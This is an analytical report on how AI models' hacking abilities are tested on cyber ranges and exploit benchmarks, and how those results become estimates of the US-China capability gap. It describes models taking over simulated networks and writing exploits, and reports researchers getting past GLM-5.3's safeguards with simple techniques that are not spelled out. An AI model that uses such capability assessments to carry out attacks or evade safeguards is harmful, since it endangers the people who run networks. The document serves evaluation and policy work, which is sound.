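Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The model starts with access to the network and must complete a chain of 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. It can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

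Mythos Preview completed this range in three of its ten runs in April 2026, and UK AISI reported an average of 22 steps across all ten. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged about 18 of the range's 32 steps, a little past halfway.

A model could average 22 steps by stopping at step 22 every time, and it would never take over the network. For an attacker who can try again, the completion rate matters more than the average. If each run independently has a 30% chance of success, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success.

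The average number of steps completed is more useful than the completion rate for comparing models that never finish. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, completed no run but averaged 16 steps. By completion rate, it would have tied with a model that got stuck at the first step. But TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so 22 of 32 steps is less than 69% of the work.

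Ten runs is also a small sample. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in six of ten runs, according to UK AISI, but luck alone could explain the difference. Its results on "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, are better evidence that it had improved. It completed that range in three of ten runs, while the April version had never completed it. However, the April version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so its failure showed little about its skill with industrial systems.

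### Choices that change a score

A model's score depends heavily on its computing budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined how scores on UK AISI's tests rose as models used more tokens. They compared each score at the token limit with the score at half the limit, and converted the difference into a rate per tenfold increase in tokens. If doubling the budget adds 1.5 percentage points, for example, the rate is about 5 points. They counted a model as still improving if its rate was at least one point. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the short tasks at 50 million tokens, as were three of five on "The Last Ones" at 100 million. Most of these scores are therefore minimum estimates of the models' ability.

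A small budget can also understate a lead, because newer models tend to make better use of a large budget. Wang and colleagues gave two Anthropic models up to six hours per case. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost stopped making progress after 30 minutes, with about 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still finding new ones well after two hours.

Testers disagree about what to limit during a test. Lee and Brumley limit turns because a time limit penalises a model whose provider's servers are slow, but a turn limit penalises a model that works in many small steps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5% on a new exploit test with a 300-turn limit and 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits.

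More attempts raise scores too. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in SRE-Bench, a reverse-engineering test, on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. ExploitBench combines the milestones from three runs, while ExploitGym allows only one run, which is another reason not to compare their percentages directly.

A model's results also depend on its supporting software, which supplies its tools and instructions and manages its memory during long tasks. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI spent two weeks improving this software for one leading model, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. To reach a 25% success rate, the improved setup needed only about 13% as many tokens as a basic one. Such work is part of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full ability.

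The same supporting software doesn't suit every model. Lee and Brumley tried sending automatic reminders during the test, for instance when a model had submitted nothing for 50 turns. With reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the engine on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because its connection failed more often. Even with the best setup, GPT-5.5 produced only one complete exploit, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview, so supporting software can't explain most of that lead. It could matter more when comparing models with similar scores. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the abilities of open-weight models in its July comparison and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

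A low score can also mean that a model gave up. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven ExploitGym cases, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Wang and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw could not be exploited.

Safeguards can reduce a model's score to zero. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 completed no exploits in ExploitGym, and the filters stopped 88% of its attempts before it took any action. Testers who want to measure ability therefore ask the developer to switch the filters off, as UK AISI and CAISI did for the American models they compared with Kimi K3. The resulting scores measure what a model can do, which for a closed model may be far more than an ordinary customer can get from it. Even with the filters off, a model can still refuse tasks because of its training. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym cases and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 refused 23, so their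 scores may understate their skill.

### Questions that may have leaked into training

ExploitBench's vulnerabilities are public, and a model may have read security researchers' published explanations of some of them in training. Lee and Brumley saw models recall general methods rather than reproduce published exploits, and their random secrets block some forms of copying, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorization.

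The problem became more pressing when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried that questions might have leaked, so it built a second test from 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39% on the new test. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original.

The drop can't all be attributed to leaks, because the new test measures only whether a model can run code of its choice, whereas ExploitBench also gives credit for earlier milestones. OpenAI warns that some of the new flaws may not allow a full exploit. During the test, GPT-6 Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have memorized. The new results are good evidence that it is much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't show how much leaks had raised either model's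 original score.

Testers can avoid most leaks by keeping their tasks secret. UK AISI withholds the details of its most sensitive tasks, mainly to prevent misuse. But outsiders then can't check whether those tasks are fair or realistic.

### What simulated networks leave out

"The Last Ones" is easier to attack than a real company network. It has no active defenders, its builders deliberately included a route to full control, and the model starts with access that a real attacker would first have to gain. The model can also take actions that would set off alarms in a real company without being penalized.

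UK AISI has since built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find their own way in. With their safeguards off, both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. But no security team was watching this network either, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

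A tester with one or two ranges can't easily tell general skill from a lucky match between a model and a network. *RangeFactory* (2026) presents a system that assembles ranges automatically from known vulnerabilities, and its collection contains 1,148 of them. Models often got into the first machine but failed to extend the attack, and they did better when they received more information about the task. The experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) add a second AI agent, which defends the network while the first attacks it without a map.

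A model's ability to evade detection may need its own score. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, measures it separately. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, against 51% for the older model. Testing on a range without defenders would show the improvement in network attacks but not the lack of progress in evasion.

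Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not break into fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reports that in tests led by experts the model broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. The two testers probably set different standards for "hardened", which has no agreed technical threshold.

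## How test scores become a gap in months

Test results come as percentages or points, while officials and journalists usually describe the capability gap in months. Testers commonly convert one into the other in two ways. Some find an earlier American model that scored about as well as the Chinese model on the same test, and count the months between the two releases. Others combine many tests into a single ability score for each model, and compare the dates when the two countries reached the same score.

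### Matching a model with an earlier one

UK AISI used the first method in July 2026. At all four difficulty levels of its short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two best American models of February. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These matches imply lags of about four months and almost seven months, so the institute reported a range of 4 to 7 months. It had earlier estimated a lag of 6 to 10 months from unpublished tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

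The estimate of 4 to 7 months combines results from two kinds of test, so its width is not a margin of error. The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few cyber ranges. A model can also stall on a cyber range because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long job, and the number of steps completed doesn't show which.

The institute also tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse. On the short tasks, the institute matched it with Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. Clark, looking at the same results, placed it somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which came out more than eight months before it. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind, since it fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best American model at hacking even when it was new.

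This method is easy to follow, but two models rarely have exactly the same score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) describes three ways to handle this. A tester can count from the American model just above the Chinese one, count from the one just below it, or draw a smooth line through all the American results and measure from the line. For Kimi K3, these gave 4.4, 5.3 and 6.1 months. All three are defensible, so a difference of a month or two between published estimates may come only from this choice.

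### One scale for many tests

CAISI and Epoch AI use item response theory, a method from exam research that can compare students who answered different questions. A question that most strong students get wrong must be hard, and a student who answers it correctly is probably strong. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that together best fit all the answers. Here the students are AI models, and the questions are tasks from many tests.

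In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's ability equals the task's difficulty, θ − δ is zero and the model succeeds half the time.

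The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds on a task are e^(θ − δ). When we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the difference in ability. A given lead in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

CAISI reports ability in points, much like a chess rating. A model that leads another by 400 points has ten times the odds of solving any given task. GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, received 1260 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800. That 460-point lead gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400) ≈ 14).

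If GPT-5.5 solves a task half the time, its odds of success are 1 to 1, so DeepSeek's are 1 to 14, or about one success in 15 attempts. The table shows the same calculation for other tasks.

| GPT-5.5's chance of success | DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 99% | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

A lead that looks enormous on moderately hard tasks is hard to see on very easy ones, so a test made up of easy tasks will make almost any two good models look alike. The three mathematics tests in the evaluation were this easy, with DeepSeek scoring 96% or 97% on each and GPT-5.5 scoring between 96% and 100%.

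A 400-point increase means the odds of solving a task are ten times higher, but people often confuse odds with probability. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the probability rises tenfold. That is impossible for a model that already succeeds half the time, because its success rate would have to reach 500%.

The factor of 14 also has a margin of error. CAISI gives each score an uncertainty of 28 points either way. If the two errors are independent, the lead is between about 420 and 500 points, and the factor is between about 11 and 18.

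The factor also does not apply to a whole test. On CAISI's capture-the-flag set, GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the tasks and DeepSeek solved 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about five times DeepSeek's. A test contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that both nearly always fail, and these bring the two averages closer together.

Epoch AI's general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, works in a similar way. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, using 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They fit whole tests instead of single tasks, with the formula

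score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability and D the test's difficulty. The extra number α measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Because the formula compares only models and tests with each other, the units are arbitrary. For the published index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains.

Both scales assume that one number can describe how capable a model is. Ho and colleagues write that this is "of course not the case" and that they assumed it for simplicity. Their formula predicted most scores fairly well, but Claude models did better than predicted on a programming test and worse on one that used images. Hacking ability could also differ from the general score, so a country whose companies concentrate on programming assistants may be closer to the lead in hacking than it is overall.

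### From points to months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date. For each country, it draws a straight line through the models that beat all of that country's earlier ones. The horizontal distance between the two lines is the lag. In May, the American line was about eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Comparing DeepSeek V4 Pro directly with GPT-5, which performed about as well and was released about eight months earlier, gives the same lag.

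For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model then available and calculates how long ago the best American model last scored at or below that level on its scale, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month lag dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

Counted this way, the lag grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model. Epoch AI's figures end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. The lag was then about eight months, a little above the average and close to what CAISI reported in May 2026.

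Single models are hard to place precisely. Epoch AI gave DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with an interval from 141.0 to 147.2. It found that the best models have improved by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the interval covers more than five months of progress at that pace. o3's score falls within the interval, so DeepSeek-V3.2 may have been as good as o3.

The lag in months can also differ from what the lag in points would suggest. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. At their long-run rate of 14 points a year, closed models would take almost seven months to gain eight points. They had probably been improving faster than that recently, so an open-weight model could match a closed model only four months old and still score far below the newest one.

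### Why the estimates disagree

These estimates all describe roughly the same competition:

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, in five subjects | 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own scores, as read by CAISI | The same model, on tests DeepSeek reported | About 2 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
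| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models from 2023 to 2025, general ability | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |

The widest disagreement is over DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the tests in DeepSeek's own technical report, it looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. It did much worse on several tests that the report left out. It solved 46% of the abstract puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 63% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, it scored 44%, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6. On better-known public tests, it was close to Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead.

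Leaked questions could explain part of this, since PortBench's questions are secret and those in the ARC-AGI-2 set are nearly so. But DeepSeek also scored lower than Opus 4.6, 32% against 46%, on CAISI's capture-the-flag set, which CAISI built from public challenges. Another possible explanation is that companies work hardest on the skills that famous tests measure.

The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 tests. It recorded when a closed model first reached each score level, such as 40% or 45%, and how many months later an open-weight model did. The lag was 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The figures were almost the same for Chinese open-weight models alone.

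The paper gives several reasons why the figure from private tests may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse. OpenAI had access to most of the problems in one of the private tests. Testers also tend to try more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given level first by luck.

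DeepSeek's flattering scores are typical of AI developers. SPAR, a research project, compared 194 scores reported by developers with independent measurements and found that the developers' scores were generally higher. Its data do not support the idea that Chinese companies are uniquely untrustworthy, so an American company's claims about its own model deserve the same caution.

The gap also depends on how much each subject counts. In May, CAISI gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so hacking made up a fifth of the total. In July it also fitted a separate scale for hacking. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was similar in general ability to GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and in hacking ability to Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The four-month figure is more relevant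 to concerns about cyberattacks.

CAISI estimated China's general lag at eight months in May and six in July, but the difference doesn't establish that the lag shrank, because CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations. The July results left out ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and added ExploitBench.

Commercial indexes weight subjects in yet another way. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months for Kimi K3, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index's weight goes to short programming problems and tasks for software agents, which were among Kimi K3's strengths.

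Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, but token prices differ greatly between companies. UK AISI reported that, at list prices, one full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help with steps that a model completes occasionally, but not with steps it can never complete. None of the estimates in the table accounts for this difference in price.

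### Gaps given as percentages

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gave the gap as a percentage. According to Business Today (2026), it said the difference between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7% in March. The Next Web (2026) set that figure beside private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, which could easily lead a reader to conclude that Americans had spent 23 times as much to get models 2.7% better.

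The percentage gap between two models' scores depends on how the scale is numbered, because ability scales have no natural zero. On Epoch AI's published index, GPT-5 scores 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130, a gap of 15%. On the original scale used by Ho and colleagues, they score 2.65 and 1.81, a gap of 46%. Stanford's 2.7% appears to come from Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. Arena's ratings have no natural zero either, and they are a weak measure of hacking ability because few of its users ask for exploits.

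Percentages from different sources can't be compared. In July, The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6%. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3%, also "the lowest on record". Neither figure would be a record low on Stanford's scale, which had shown a gap of 2.7% in March.

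### Looking back and looking forward

All the estimates in months so far are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the best American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Someone who has to prepare for Chinese models with today's American abilities needs the forward-looking gap, which is how long China will take to match the best current American model.

If both countries improved at the same steady pace, the two gaps would be equal. They differ when the leader jumps ahead. If an American company released a far better model tomorrow, the forward-looking gap could grow by many months, but the backward-looking gap would stay the same, because the date on which an American model first reached China's present level would not change.

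Mythos Preview was such a jump. scaling01 estimated its score on Epoch AI's scale at 161 and Kimi K3's at about 156. Kimi K3's backward-looking gap was about five months, and Mythos Preview did not affect it. But scaling01 also extended the trend of the best Chinese models and projected that they would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The trends of Moonshot and Z.ai on their own gave about nine months. These projections are for general ability, and China may match a particular skill, such as writing exploits, much earlier or much later.

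UK AISI describes the gap as the time defenders will have to prepare, but its estimate of 4 to 7 months is based on past results. It acknowledges that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The estimate therefore doesn't guarantee security teams at least four months.

Testers prefer to look backward because the answer already exists. They can measure the forward-looking gap for a new American model only after a Chinese model has caught up with it. Until then, an average over recent American models would include the gaps that closed quickly and leave out those still open, so China would always seem to be catching up faster than before. To avoid this error, *How far behind are open models?* assigns each gap to the date the open-weight model closed it. OpenAI's o1-preview came out in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1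 matched it on several tests in January 2025, so the paper records a gap of 4.3 months for January 2025.

### Release dates and unreleased models

Testers count from release dates because companies seldom reveal when they finished training a model. Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement, although it may not have been the version that Anthropic later described. If American companies generally wait longer than Chinese ones before release, the usual estimates understate China's lag. For example, if American companies waited six weeks and Chinese companies waited two, the true lag would be about a month longer than the lag measured from release dates.

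The estimated gap can change a lot depending on whether models are dated by when they were released or by when the lab first had them. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* notes that Kimi K2.6, released in April, scored slightly higher on the Artificial Analysis index than Opus 4.6, released in February, and concludes that China was less than two months behind. In reply, a reader pointed out that Anthropic already had Mythos in February, while Moonshot had probably released K2.6 within a couple of weeks of finishing it, and put the true gap at about six months. Neither figure is well supported, because the first relies on a single index and the second on a guess about Moonshot's schedule.

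Unreleased models usually change the backward-looking gap by only weeks, because a country's public models reach the same level soon afterwards. They matter much more for the forward-looking gap. If the best American model is still inside a laboratory, outsiders don't know what China has to match, and a secret Chinese model could mean that China has already matched the best public one. CAISI compared only publicly released models in May, so its eight-month figure doesn't account for unreleased ones.

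### An American agency as judge

CAISI answers to a Commerce Secretary who has cited its results as proof of American dominance, so it is reasonable to ask whether it can grade Chinese models fairly.

A commenter in the online discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* was suspicious that the American government had found American models to do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run". The commenter thought it more likely that DeepSeek had tuned its model for public tests, but would not have been surprised if a Chinese tester had reached the opposite conclusion. Testers can unintentionally bias the results by looking harder for faults in the setup of some models than of others.

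CAISI's main answer is that it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. This prevents a tester from running 30 tests and publishing only the ten that suit it, but a tester could still choose, at the start, subjects in which American models are known to be strong.

Other details count in CAISI's favour. It ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on a science test to check its setup. For GLM-5.2 it used Z.ai's special instructions for mathematics tests, without which the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower. Of the tests with private questions, only PortBench is CAISI's own. The ARC Prize Foundation, which is not part of the government, made ARC-AGI-2.

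CAISI also publishes results that favour Chinese models. CAISI (2025) reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93% to 92%, but trailed on a hacking test, 40% to 74%. In May, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than an American model of similar ability on five of seven tests.

The best check on CAISI's hacking results comes from UK AISI, which has its own tasks. On the short ones, it matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, as CAISI did. Because the two testers used different tasks, bias at one of them is unlikely to explain the agreement. The results for DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to compare, because CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag covers five subjects, while UK AISI's estimates cover hacking alone. They put the model five months behind on short tasks and more than seven months behind on "The Last Ones", which suggests a somewhat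 smaller lag.

UK AISI is a close partner of CAISI, and the two tested Kimi K3 together, so that evaluation isn't an independent check. Both institutes acknowledge that the estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability was unusually uncertain, because it rested only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks.

Britain's published comparison also covers only hacking. The nearest outside check on general ability is the forum post's set of private tests, most of which private groups run. Chinese models lag by 8 to 10 months on those tests, at least as long as the lag CAISI found. CAISI therefore does not seem to have exaggerated the American lead, unless the private tests are biased against models that run on outside hosts. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it had set up itself.

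## Claims that Chinese models have caught up, and what tests found

Between June and December 2026, people described four Chinese models as level, or nearly level, with the best American ones: Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. In many of these claims, they named no test or mentioned "Mythos" without saying which version. Outside testers measured the hacking ability of all four models, and their results are needed to see what had become equal.

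### GLM-5.2: finding bugs and exploiting them

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June. The company rated the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 but reported no hacking scores, so the claims about hacking came from others. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 equal to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent, at roughly half the running cost, and cited evaluations by two software companies, Semgrep and Graphistry. Semgrep's evaluation was a narrow test of bug-finding. The headline of SecureWorld's *Alert* said GLM-5.2 "Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding".

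The headline's claim is only about finding bugs, but a commentator quoted in the same article said that freely available Chinese models democratize "the ability to exploit vulnerabilities". Exploiting vulnerabilities is a different skill from finding them, and CAISI measured it in an assessment dated 8 July. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench, little more than a third of Mythos Preview's 57%. It came closer on short capture-the-flag exercises, where its 39% was about three-fifths of Mythos Preview's 66%.

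GLM-5.2 also trailed two publicly released models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and 71% on the exercises, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38% and 48%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, from February. CAISI didn't test how well the models find unknown flaws, so its results don't contradict the headline's claim, but they do rule out the broader reading that GLM-5.2 could do what had made Mythos Preview alarming.

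UK AISI found the same weakness in longer attacks. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of 32 steps and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 reached step 16 on average. A full attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.6.

A Chinese model that fully matched the April version of Mythos would still have been behind the best American models of June. Anthropic released Mythos 5 a week before GLM-5.2 came out, and later in June Axios reported that an upgraded version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on important tests.

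Some sceptics dismissed the Chinese models without looking at test results. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the advanced chips and the data for a competitive frontier model. Those shortages may well slow Chinese companies down, but we can't judge from them how good a particular model is.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. Refusals therefore did not limit its performance on those tasks.

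### 360's claim

The Chinese security company 360 has claimed to have an equivalent of Mythos. There is much less evidence for this than for the claims about Z.ai's and Moonshot's models. Neither CAISI's July comparison nor the table Z.ai published in August includes a 360 model, although five of the eight models in Z.ai's table are Chinese.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without Z.ai's help by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. To check a system that stays inside a company, outsiders need either access to it or its scores on a public test. A long list of discovered vulnerabilities wouldn't be enough, because 360 employs experienced security researchers and a list doesn't show how much of the work the model did, how much computing it used or how many false alarms people had to discard. Anthropic's first claims about Mythos Preview raised similar doubts, which eased after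 UK AISI tested the model. Until outsiders test 360's system too, the company's claim is weak evidence about the gap.

### Kimi K3: good at programming, weaker at exploits

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and described it as nearly equal to the best American models. It came first in a test of building web pages, and some news outlets announced in headlines that the American lead had gone. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of its hacking ability a week after the launch, before Moonshot released the weights. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only a selection of their tests.

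The table compares Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, released a month earlier, and with the average of the best American models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run code of the model's choice | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average steps on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Shen (2026) pointed out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the testers didn't name the American models. Without names, readers can't look up the models' release dates, so they can't convert the scores directly into a lag in months.

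On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored below the 41% that CAISI had measured two weeks earlier for GPT-5.5, a model from April. On the range, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, between the 16 of Opus 4.6, released in February, and the 22 of Mythos Preview, announced in April. That puts Kimi K3 between three and five months behind on this range.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The other nine must have averaged about 15 steps, a little under half of the range. The best American models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the range, had done so in three of ten attempts in April, but ten attempts are too few to show that a model that succeeds three times is better than one that succeeds once. Three months after Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview, Kimi K3's developer was about to publish the weights of a model that could sometimes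 carry out the same simulated attack and didn't refuse any of the hacking tasks.

These findings are consistent with Moonshot's programming results, but those results didn't establish that Kimi K3 had also caught up at hacking. People could easily infer that it had, because Carlini and colleagues had attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general progress in programming and reasoning. Kimi K3 can build excellent web pages but failed to turn any of 41 browser flaws into a takeover, which shows that programming and hacking ability are only loosely linked.

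### GLM-5.3: ahead on one test and far behind on two

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights later. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai's page for the model, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai trained the model for one skill and it gained others as well. The model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the later stage in which a model practises tasks with feedback.

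This time the developer did report hacking scores:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, cases solved in two hours | 105 | 29 | 36 | 80 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, cases solved in six hours | 130 | 39 | 70 | 120 | 247 | 293 |

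*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026), a report by ChinaTechNews, described GLM-5.3 as "narrowly edging out" Mythos 5 on CyberGym. The lead is 0.7 percentage points, or about ten flaws out of 1,507. Z.ai ran the test once, and on a test of this size, chance alone typically moves a score by about a point in either direction, so the two models were effectively tied.

It is also unclear which American model they tied with. ChinaTechNews attributed the 83.8% to Mythos 5, but Z.ai's table labels that column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". The label probably means that when the safeguards on Fable, the public version, blocked a request, another model took over. That could lower the score. If so, the effect was probably small, because Fable could hardly have scored 78% on ExploitBench if its safeguards had kept blocking requests.

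GLM-5.3 was far behind the American models on the two exploit tests. In six hours, it solved about half as many ExploitGym cases as Fable 5 and fewer than half as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. Raising the time limit from two hours to six added 25 cases for GLM-5.3, 66 for Fable 5 and 77 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The American lead would therefore be larger for an attacker who could let a model run longer.

Z.ai deserves some credit for publishing these figures beside the flattering one. They also show that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score in two months, and that it overtook Opus 4.8 on every measure in the table.

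The company also announced that its models had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in real software. ChinaTechNews puts the number at 2,436 in 269 projects, found with the help of two universities and several Chinese security firms. Axios describes more than 1,000 of them as "critical and high", but ChinaTechNews describes more than 1,000 as medium to high. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000, but with different partners, software and budgets, so the totals don't show which model is better at finding vulnerabilities.

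### What outsiders found in GLM-5.3

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. That ranking compares it only with other open-weight models, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.3 equals the best closed ones.

Anthropic made the stronger claim twelve days later. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was good at building complete exploits without human help. They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against the safeguarded Claude models they tested.

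Others stated the claim a little more strongly when they repeated it. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, describes the Chinese model as approaching the American one. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee called GLM-5.3's level "comparable to Mythos Preview" and used the finding in November to argue that Chinese models were no longer safely six months behind.

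Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers and officials think Chinese models are dangerous. But it knows Mythos Preview better than any outside tester does, and independent figures support its assessment. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57% on ExploitBench, and Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3, though they used different setups, so the similar scores are only rough support. Z.ai had also claimed that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, and Japan's AI Safety Institute found the same on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

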